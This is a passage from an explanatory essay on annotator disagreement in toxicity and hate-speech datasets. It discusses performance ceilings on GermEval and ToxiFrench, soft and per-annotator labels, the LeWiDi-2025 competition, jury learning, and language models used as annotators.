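Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more consistent, and hiding from the classifier some of the information they used. The classifier agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 settings. This proportion doesn't show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers chose the settings to produce both outcomes. The more useful result is that the classifier lacked information the annotators had in all eight of the other settings.

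A classifier can score higher than the level of agreement between annotators, and Richie and colleagues cite 20 published systems, from six papers, that did. The older belief that agreement sets an upper limit seemed right partly because classifiers used to miss much of what people notice in a text, so they rarely reached that level. Datasets with low agreement also tend to produce low scores, so low agreement is still a useful warning.

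*Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) treats its classifier as one more annotator. For the category "perspective", alpha was 0.68 among the human annotators and 0.73 with the classifier included, which suggests that the classifier agreed with the people more than they agreed with each other. For two other categories, including the classifier lowered alpha slightly.

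### The 90% bound in ToxiFrench

Delaval and colleagues concluded from their annotators' agreement that no classifier could score much above 90% on their data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had labelled about 90% of the comments as non-toxic with high confidence, and a native French speaker labelled the rest. To check the labels, the researchers drew 500 comments, half of them toxic. When the same annotator labelled them again, 97–98% of the answers matched the first round. A second annotator agreed with the first on 90% of the comments.

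The bound is too low for their own benchmark. Its difficult comments follow the main annotator's judgement, so what limits the score is how consistent that person is. If two rounds by the same person match 97.5% of the time, the range above puts the ceiling between 97.5% and 98.7%. The best existing model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, reached 87%. It was therefore about 11 points below the ceiling, not three. (It had also supplied most of the non-toxic labels, which might favour it, though Delaval and colleagues reply that other models were nearly perfect on those comments too.)

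The two annotators' disagreements also seem to be largely systematic. They agreed on 97% of the toxic comments, which implies that they agreed on only about 83% of the non-toxic ones. In most disputes, the second annotator called a comment toxic and the main one did not. A classifier can learn that the main annotator is more lenient, but it can't learn to predict random slips.

The two annotators agree on 90% of comments, so a classifier that perfectly imitated the main annotator would match the second only 90% of the time. If both annotators' labels counted equally, the highest possible average accuracy would be 95%, because any label for a disputed comment matches one of the two annotators.

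### When every annotator makes the same mistake

Mistakes that all annotators share do not lower the ceiling. Suppose 5 of 100 comments contain a dialect expression that every annotator mistakes for an insult. The annotators agree perfectly, so q is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. A classifier that repeats the mistake can get a perfect score, but one that labels those comments correctly gets at most 95%, so anyone choosing between them by score would choose the worse one.

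Sap and colleagues, for example, found that more conservative participants rated posts in African American English as more toxic. A team of only such annotators might agree closely, and a classifier trained on their gold labels would learn the same tendency. If the same team also labelled the test comments, the problem would not show in the classifier's score.

Agreement between annotators limits their own average accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, for questions with a correct answer, this accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the annotators' average agreement. The average covers all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. The proof assumes that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right.

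For three annotators who agree 79% of the time, the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.79)/9, or 0.86, and its square root is 0.93. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most 93%, and a classifier known to be right more often than that would be more accurate than the average annotator. The result doesn't set a minimum for the annotators' accuracy. If they all made the same mistakes, they would agree perfectly and the limit would be 100%, however often they were wrong.

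### How good were the GermEval classifiers?

The best macro-F1 scores at GermEval 2021 were 71.75% for toxic comments, 69.98% for engaging ones and 76.26% for fact-claiming ones. A program that always gave the more common answer would have scored between 38% and 43%. Most teams used transformer neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text, and nearly all the best entries combined several models.

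Risch and colleagues also published each entry's average precision and recall. Together with the size of each class, these figures are enough to work out how many of the 944 test comments the best systems got right:

| | Toxic | Engaging | Fact-claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best macro-F1 | 0.718 | 0.700 | 0.763 |
| Comments with the label that the system found | 192 of 350 | 121 of 253 | 251 of 314 |
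| Other comments that it wrongly marked | 83 of 594 | 77 of 691 | 156 of 630 |
| Alpha between the system and the gold labels | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Annotators' alphas for the features, 2020 | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.85 |

The best systems missed nearly half of the toxic comments and more than half of the engaging ones. They also agreed with the gold labels far less than the annotators agreed with each other about individual features. The annotators' alphas for the three main labels are unpublished, so we can't compare the two exactly.

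A rough estimate of the ceiling is still possible, because F1 is positive agreement calculated with a classifier in place of one annotator. If two annotators have an alpha of α, their macro-F1 against each other, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is (1 + α)/2. If the annotators' alpha for "toxic" was 0.80, a plausible guess given the features, one annotator would have a macro-F1 of 0.90 against another, and the ceiling for a classifier would be roughly between 0.90 and 0.95.

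On that assumption, annotator disagreement would explain between 0.05 and 0.10 of the 0.28 gap between the best toxic score and 1. With an alpha of 0.70, it would explain at most 0.15. Alpha would have to be about 0.42 or lower for disagreement to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely because the annotators reached at least 0.73 on every toxic feature with a published value.

Missing context is harder to assess because the annotators' alpha does not reflect it. The annotators had more information about each discussion than the classifiers, which received only the text. Labels that depend on this extra information lower the best score a text-only classifier can reach.

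### From cross-validation to later comments

Bornheim and colleagues, whose team FHAC had the best toxic and fact-claiming scores, also tested their classifiers on the 2019 comments using five-fold cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of the comments, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth. The table compares these results with the scores of a larger version of the same system on the official 2020 test comments.

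| Label | Cross-validation, 2019 | Test, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.726 | 0.716 | −0.010 |
| Engaging | 0.780 | 0.699 | −0.081 |
| Fact-claiming | 0.784 | 0.763 | −0.021 |

The engaging score of 0.78 is evidence that the 2019 labels were consistent enough for a classifier to score at least that high. For label noise to limit the same system to 0.70, the 2020 labels would have to be much noisier. But the annotators' alpha for arguments, by far the most common engaging feature, had risen from 0.72 to 0.80.

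Changes in the comments are a more likely cause. The share of engaging comments that proposed solutions rose from 10% in 2019 to 20% in 2020 (before the organisers reduced the test set), while the share that cited information fell from 21% to 13%. A classifier trained on the 2019 comments had fewer proposals to learn from. The larger team of annotators may also have had a different idea of what counts as an argument. Its members agreed with each other, but high agreement within both teams would not reveal a difference between them.

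Cross-validation is also an easier test. Bornheim and colleagues divided the comments at random, so comments from the same discussion could appear in both the training and test parts. That may have raised all three scores, but it doesn't explain why only the engaging score fell so much.

For toxic comments, part of the shortfall probably comes from the classifiers themselves. Anke Stoll, one of the GermEval organisers, and three other researchers later tested BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on more than 24,000 German comments about politicians. TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025) reports that the models flagged open insults and vulgarity well but often missed stereotyping and discrimination. Discrimination and sarcasm had become much more common in the GermEval discussions by 2020.

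### Joint training and newer models

Bornheim and colleagues found no benefit from training a classifier on all three labels together, although engaging comments often make factual claims and the classifier could have used one label to predict another. In cross-validation, the average macro-F1 over the three labels was 0.763 with joint training and 0.768 with separate training. On the test comments, the scores were 0.726 and 0.727. The team had first reported 0.699 for separate training, but corrected it after finding a software bug.

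By contrast, Morgan and colleagues found that joint training beat separate training for every label and every model in their experiments. Bornheim and colleagues averaged the predictions of dozens or hundreds of models, which may already have provided the stability that joint training gives a single model. Either way, joint training can only help a classifier get closer to the ceiling, because it can't make an ambiguous comment's gold label more predictable from the text.

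Later language models did not improve much on the 2021 results. Leitner and Rehm (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification*, further trained four open models on the same data. Their best macro-F1 scores were 0.70 for toxic, 0.67 for engaging and 0.77 for fact-claiming comments. Without this training, the best scores from models given the category definitions, with or without eight examples per category, were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.59.

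Scores stayed the same for four years, but they may not have reached a ceiling, because the newer models learned from the same small training set, saw no more of the discussions and faced the same change between 2019 and 2020. They were also small (at most nine billion parameters where Leitner and Rehm give a size), so their results are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. The low scores of models without further training also suggest that a short definition did not convey the annotators' standard.

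Having people label test comments again could show how much of the shortfall comes from the labels. The best toxic classifier disagreed with the gold label on 241 test comments. Researchers could mix these with comments it classified correctly and give them all to several trained annotators. Half the annotators would see only the comment text, and half would see the whole discussion. If annotators disagree within both groups, the comments are ambiguous. If only those who saw the discussion choose the gold label, the classifier lacked context. If both groups choose it, the classifier made an avoidable mistake. If both groups consistently reject it, that would suggest a labelling error or a different reading of the codebook.

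### Scoring a classifier against individual annotators

A classifier that predicts the majority vote on every comment gets a perfect score when the gold labels come from the same votes. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked instead how many individual annotators would agree with each prediction. To avoid penalising a classifier for annotators' slips, they first estimated how often people depart from their own usual answer.

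Their main example was Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments, each rated by between four and ten annotators. Some annotators had judged the same comment more than once, which gave the researchers 100,696 repeated judgements. Their method has four steps:

1. **Estimate inconsistency.** They sorted comments into 20 bands by the share of "toxic" votes and measured how often annotators contradicted themselves in each band. If annotators depart from their usual answer with probability f, two answers by the same person differ with probability 2f(1 − f). For comments with 55% to 60% toxic votes, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18.
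2. **Correct the votes.** For a yes/no label, the corrected share of an answer is (p − f)/(1 − 2f), where p is its share of the votes. A comment with six toxic votes out of ten goes from 60% toxic to about 65%. If f is larger than the minority's share, the minority disappears.
3. **Draw new labels.** For each comment, they drew about ten labels at random according to the corrected shares.
4. **Score the classifier.** They compared its single prediction for the comment with each of those labels.

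If f is 0.05 for every comment in the invented dataset with q at 0.95 and 0.60, the correction raises agreement on the clear comments from 95% to 100%, but on the ambiguous ones only from 60% to 61%. The best classifier's accuracy against individuals rises from 84.5% to 88.3%. The remaining 11.7% of labels come from people who consistently hold the minority view.

Gordon and colleagues evaluated the toxicity classifiers by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

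| Classifier | ROC AUC against majority labels | ROC AUC against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the majority answer | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| A neural network they trained | 0.973 | 0.726 |

The correction "from .95 to .73" in their summary combines figures from two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published result for the task, and the 0.73 is the score of the ideal classifier that always predicts the majority answer. The score of the network they trained dropped from 0.973 to 0.726.

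The ideal classifier's recall against individual annotators' judgements was 0.494, so about half of the corrected "toxic" judgements concern comments that most annotators consider non-toxic. Because non-toxic judgements are much more common, the published figures imply that the classifier would still match roughly nine in ten individual judgements. An ROC AUC of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that it would displease 27% of people.

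A classifier could reach an ROC AUC above 0.734 against individuals. The ideal classifier gives only yes/no answers, so it gives the same rank to a comment that a bare majority finds toxic and one that everybody finds toxic. In the invented dataset with equally common labels, yes/no answers have an ROC AUC of 0.845 against individuals. Ranking the same comments by the share of people who find them toxic would raise it to 0.92. Gordon and colleagues chose yes/no answers because a site must eventually remove a comment or leave it up, and their limit is the relevant one for that decision.

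The result also depends on the method for estimating inconsistency. Without correction, the ideal classifier's ROC AUC was 0.697. An alternative method, which predicts each annotator's answers from patterns in everyone's votes and needs no repeated judgements, gave 0.806. The drop is large with either method, but the second decimal is not very reliable.

Gordon and colleagues checked the correction on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times. They treated the annotator's most frequent answer as the true opinion, then applied the correction to just one answer per annotator. The correction brought ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the value based on the most frequent answers, and accuracy 27.4% closer, so most of the error remained.

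They also applied the method to tasks with less room for opinion. When annotators picked the meaning of a word in a sentence, the ideal classifier matched 99.7% of the corrected individual labels. It matched 91.1% for recognising objects in small images, but only 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles about climate. The method therefore does not always produce low scores against individual labels.

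Gold labels are still better for testing a classifier that enforces a written rule, while individual judgements help to estimate how many readers would object to a removal. Gordon and colleagues point out that even this estimate describes the annotators, who may not resemble the site's readers.

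## Training and testing classifiers on the spread of judgements

A project that keeps its annotators' individual judgements can train a classifier on them instead of reducing them to one gold label. The classifier can then predict what share of annotators would choose a label, how each annotator would answer, or what a chosen panel would decide. Suppose 60% of annotators call the comment about the night buses toxic:

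| What the classifier predicts | Data it needs | Example of output |
|---|---|---|
| A soft label, the share of annotators who choose a label | Several judgements per comment | 60% would call the comment toxic |
| Each annotator's label | Several judgements per comment, annotator IDs, and many judgements per person | Annotator 1 would call it toxic and annotator 2 would not |
| The verdict of a chosen panel | All of the above, plus facts about the annotators, such as age or gender | Seven of these twelve people would call it toxic, so the verdict is "toxic" |

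The public GermEval files contain only the final labels, so nobody can train any of these on them. Kumar and colleagues' American dataset supports all three because it includes five ratings per comment and details about each annotator.

### Scoring a predicted share

Accuracy ignores how well a classifier predicts the split. If the gold label is "toxic", a classifier that predicts 60% and one that predicts 95% are both correct. Cross-entropy separates them. For a yes/no label, it is

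−[s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)]

where s is the soft label and p is the predicted share. Lower values are better.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of "toxic" judgements | 60% | 95% |
| Verdict | toxic (correct) | toxic (correct) |
| Cross-entropy against the gold label (s = 1) | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy against the soft label (s = 0.6) | 0.67 | 1.23 |

Training on the gold label rewards B's confidence, while training on the soft label rewards A's accurate estimate of the split.

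The best possible cross-entropy is lower when annotators agree more. A's prediction is perfect but scores 0.67, while a prediction of 90% for a comment that everyone calls toxic is less accurate but scores 0.11. Average scores from two datasets therefore can't be compared directly if one has more disputed comments. A prediction of 100% also has an infinite cross-entropy if even one annotator disagrees.

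Manhattan distance avoids both problems by adding up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. It is 0 for A and 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for B.

A soft label based on few judgements is unreliable. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the soft label will then be 0 or 1. These errors partly cancel out when a classifier is trained on many comments, but they make any single comment's soft label a poor measure of how divided people are.

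### Soft labels for emotions, and one annotator's blanks

For *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Emily Öhman and Anna Koufakou had three annotators each label the 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of eight emotions per sentence. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness.

They trained the language model BERT on different versions of the labels. Their "hard" label marks an emotion as present if *any* annotator chose it, rather than a majority. One soft label is the share of annotators who chose the emotion, and another also accounts for how intense they rated it.

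| Training labels | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Cross-entropy against soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.616 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| Soft | 0.589 | 0.599 | 0.577 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.548 |

Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all eight emotions before calculating F1. Hard labels gave the best F1, while soft labels brought the predictions closer to the spread of the annotators' judgements. Öhman and Koufakou conclude that preserving disagreement does not necessarily raise F1 but can give more realistic probabilities.

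The models learned little in either case. Answering 50% for every emotion in every sentence would give a cross-entropy of 0.693, barely worse than the hard-label model. The annotators' label counts suggest that always answering 27%, roughly the average share, would give about 0.58. Assigning all eight emotions to every sentence would give a micro-F1 of about 0.57, because around 40% of the hard labels are positive. The results come from a single training run, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

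One annotator labelled only 184 sentences and left the rest blank, although "no emotion" was an option. When the blanks were counted as "no", this person's macro-F1 with each of the other two annotators was about 0.08. On the 184 labelled sentences alone, it was 0.39 with one and 0.38 with the other.

The low value mostly reflects missing data rather than disagreement. This annotator assigned about 200 labels in total, while one of the others assigned about 3,300. The pair's micro-F1 was 0.09, and it could not have exceeded 0.11 even if all 200 labels had matched.

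Counting blanks as "no" would also have distorted the soft labels. On the other 1,493 sentences, an emotion's soft label could not have exceeded two thirds, even when both remaining annotators chose that emotion. Öhman and Koufakou therefore treated the blanks as missing.

Their correction keeps only sentences in which the third annotator saw an emotion, and these were easier for everyone. The other two annotators' macro-F1 with each other was 0.49 on these sentences and 0.38 on the full text. The choice of sentences therefore explains part of the improvement.

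The soft labels are also calculated only from annotators who chose at least one emotion, which apparently excludes those who judged that there was no emotion as well as those who gave no answer. Doing the same with toxic comments would be a serious mistake. If one annotator ticked "toxic" and two pressed "none of these", the soft label would be 1 instead of one third.

### Predicting each annotator

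A soft label doesn't show who disagrees. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share the layers that process the text, so those layers learn from everyone's labels. Each annotator also has a small final layer that learns only from the posts that person judged.

They give a good reason for doing this, which is that majority labels can contradict each other even when each annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose different people judge two posts that contain the same phrase. Two of three annotators may find the phrase hateful in the first post, while two of three find it harmless in the second.

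They tested the idea on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled an average of 4,807 posts each for hate speech. The model predicted each annotator's label, and the majority vote of its predictions had an F1 of 0.595 against the real majority labels, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on the majority labels. It took 22 minutes to train, and the majority-label model took 21. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and gave a lower F1 (0.535), probably because each model learned only from the posts one person had labelled.

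The spread of the predicted votes also indicated which posts had divided the real annotators, and did so better than an ordinary classifier's confidence. But a simpler model, trained to predict only the amount of disagreement, did about as well as the per-annotator model. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual amount. A site that only wants to find disputed comments may therefore not need to model individual annotators.

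The method also needs many judgements from each annotator. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, where some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, the per-annotator model beat the ordinary one for only two of six emotions.

### Hate speech or merely offensive?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator outputs on the HateXplain dataset. Three crowd workers labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, all three found the post harmful but disagreed over whether it was hate speech or offensive.

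| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy on hateful/offensive splits | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Average confidence when wrong on those splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Neither alternative solved the problem of disputed posts. On those with an "offensive" gold label, the per-annotator model was right 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the majority-label model.

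This is weaker evidence against soft labels than it seems. Accuracy here means matching a majority label that one of three annotators rejected, and another three annotators might have reversed many of those labels. Soft labels are meant to train a model to predict the two-to-one split itself, which accuracy doesn't measure.

The per-annotator model was also at a disadvantage. It had a separate output for each of 106 people, some of whom had labelled as few as 50 training posts, and it averaged all the outputs to make its final prediction. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure the minority views captured in the separate outputs.

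They describe the lower confidence on mistakes as better calibration, meaning that a model's confidence more closely matches how often it is right. The drop is encouraging, but averaging 106 different answers tends to lower confidence on every post. Better calibration would also require the model to stay confident when it is right.

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, which helps explain the disagreements. When two annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", their highlighted words had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label on these posts. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

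This suggests that the annotators noticed the same insult but differed over how serious it was. It doesn't rule out carelessness, since even an inattentive reader may highlight an obvious slur. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the two categories with a scale from 1 to 5, which would record a small difference in severity as a small disagreement. A site that bans only hate speech would still need to choose a cutoff on that scale.

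### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements task

Researchers can compare these methods more fairly by scoring the predicted spread itself. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that took this approach with 15 teams. In one task, systems predicted the share of annotators who chose each answer. In the other, they predicted each annotator's answer.

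The 2023 competition had used datasets on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. None of the four datasets in 2025 was about toxicity:

- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 short exchanges in English, which 872 people rated from 1 to 6.
- **Irony:** 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with yes/no labels from 506 people.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity.
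- **Inference:** 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people chose whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one answer.

The organisers had used cross-entropy in earlier years but replaced it because of its counterintuitive properties. They scored predicted shares for irony and inference by Manhattan distance, and predictions on the two rating scales by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If half the annotators rate a reply 1, a quarter rate it 2 and a quarter rate it 3, predicting that everyone will choose 1 gives a distance of 0.75, while predicting that everyone will choose 6 gives 4.25.

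The baseline always gave the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better, but scores for different datasets aren't comparable.

| | Shares: best system | Shares: baseline | Individuals: best system | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
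| Inference | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The irony task is the closest to ordinary comment labelling, with yes/no answers and about five annotators per item from a large pool. The best system's prediction of the share of "ironic" judgements was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of that error was unavoidable because so few people judged each item. If 60% of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 60% would still differ from the share among five random annotators by about 17 points on average.

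Predicting individual annotators' judgements was harder still. The best system got 28.9% of the irony judgements wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

The gains were much larger on the two small datasets, where the same four people had judged nearly every item and explained their answers in writing. Systems that used these explanations did best. New comments on a newspaper's site come without such explanations, so the newspaper could not expect similar gains from its classifier.

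Two teams that gave language models examples of each annotator's earlier answers took first and second place overall. The winners found that these examples helped a great deal and that demographic information had a negligible effect. Another team, with a smaller model, benefited from knowing nationality and ethnicity. The three leading teams predicted each annotator's answers first and then added them up to get the shares.

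Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues note that the competition therefore doesn't show how well the systems would predict the judgements of new annotators.

### Choosing the panel

A model of individual annotators lets a site decide whose judgements should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name, in which the user fills twelve jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a parents' forum whose jury is half women and includes eight parents.

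The system works in four steps:

1. It draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the description.
2. It predicts how each juror would rate the comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
3. It averages the ratings within each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. With the cutoff in the study, an average of 1 or more means "toxic".

The output also includes how often the 100 juries reached each verdict and how each juror would have voted. The system predicts these ratings from comments each person judged earlier, only 20 in most cases, so the real people never see the new comment.

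Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' data. A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how individuals differed within their groups. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which suggests that the standard classifier had represented their judgements especially badly.

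The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as a jury with the dataset's own mix of annotators would have. On average, these juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators disagreed 46% of the time on comments where the verdicts differed and 37% of the time on the rest.

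The 14% probably reflects the change of model as well as the moderators' choices. The standard classifier was trained without information about individual annotators, so some verdicts would probably have changed whatever jury the moderators chose. It would be fairer to compare each chosen jury with a jury that mirrors the dataset, using the same model for both.

### Can language models supply the missing votes?

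Collecting many judgements per comment is expensive, and one alternative is to ask several language models. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments. All four labelled the same fifth of the 58,000 comments.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.39 for hateful content and −0.001 for sarcasm. The models mostly agreed that comments were not hateful. Of the comments that at least one model labelled hateful, only 1.35% got that label from all four. Nearly every comment labelled sarcastic got that label from only one model.

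People had also labelled 500 of the comments and called 46 of them hateful. Claude called 26 of the 500 hateful, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. On average, a model missed 80% of the comments that people had called hateful. Averaging the four models' answers into a soft label would give those 46 comments a mean value of 0.20.

Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' low count of hateful comments to an instruction to answer "No" when unsure. The instruction may well have contributed, but the human annotators had it too and still found far more hateful comments. Running the models again without it would show how much it matters.

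Models may do better if asked to predict how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared asking a model what share of annotators would choose a label with asking it ten times for the most likely human answer and counting the replies. Asking for the share was better in more than 90% of comparisons. This makes sense, because a model that expects a 60–40 split should give the majority's answer all ten times.

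On randomly chosen Gab posts, the best language model's predictions of the share of "hateful" judgements were off by 13.5 percentage points on average. Those of a much smaller model trained on thousands of human judgements were off by 11.5. On posts chosen because annotators were closely divided, the best language model was off by 17.0 points and the small trained models by about 25. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 16.7 points on these posts, so none of the models reliably predicted that annotators were divided.

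Models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse than ordinary models on the posts that divided annotators. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The ordinary models' answers more often took people's different backgrounds into account, and these models did better when prompted to reason step by step.

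These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for the best current ones, but work from 2026 still points to a gap. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), Kulmizev and colleagues found that model annotations only partly reproduced human disagreement and that the match varied between models. Judging by its title, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. A project that uses model votes should check them against several human judgements on at least a sample of its comments.

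### Many perspectives, one decision

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and classifiers should preserve annotators' different judgements. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting a "site of discrimination" that silences minority perspectives. If a few annotators recognise a slur that the others don't know, a majority vote removes the most informed judgements from the data.

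Moderators must either keep a comment or remove it, however many perspectives the data preserve. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and their system also produces a single verdict. They argue that the choice of whose judgement prevails should be explicit, instead of depending on who happened to label the data.

A soft label does not protect a minority by itself. If 20% of annotators find a comment toxic and the site removes comments above 50%, the comment stays up, as it would under a majority vote. The outcome changes only if the site lowers the threshold or gives some people's judgements more weight. The case for giving a group's members extra weight is strongest when the comment is about that group. It is weaker as a general rule, because people within a group also disagree a lot.

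Perspectivism also suits descriptive labels better than prescriptive ones, because a site shouldn't let votes about offensiveness override a written rule.

**Thresholds.** A predicted share lets a site take account of the harm done by each kind of error. Let L be the harm to each person who finds a comment toxic if it stays up, and R the harm to each person who finds it acceptable if it comes down. Removal does less harm when the share who find the comment toxic exceeds

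R/(L + R)

If both harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A political forum that considers wrongful removal twice as harmful as exposure would use 67%, and a support group that considers exposure three times as harmful as wrongful removal would use 25%. The forum would keep the comment if it used classifier A's prediction of 60% and remove it if it used classifier B's 95%.

**Human review.** A site can send comments with a predicted share near its threshold to a moderator. In Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' study, the predicted votes were more divided when the model got the majority label wrong. The variance of the votes, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 for wrong predictions and 0.049 for right ones. Some wrong predictions had nearly unanimous predicted votes, so moderators who reviewed only divided cases would miss them.

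A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split over a comment, or that the classifier can't reliably predict their judgements. A moderator who reads the whole discussion can help in the second case. If people are split, one moderator's opinion only adds another vote, so the site needs a rule for such comments or a panel to decide them.

**Appeals.** Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist who wonders whether a post was removed because the annotators had different political views. Jury learning could show how the jurors were predicted to vote and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. A site could also prioritise appeals against narrow verdicts, since another jury might well have decided differently. Showing the predicted votes would not make the removal fair, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own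 decisions. They argue that the platform remains responsible and should publish the make-up of its juries.
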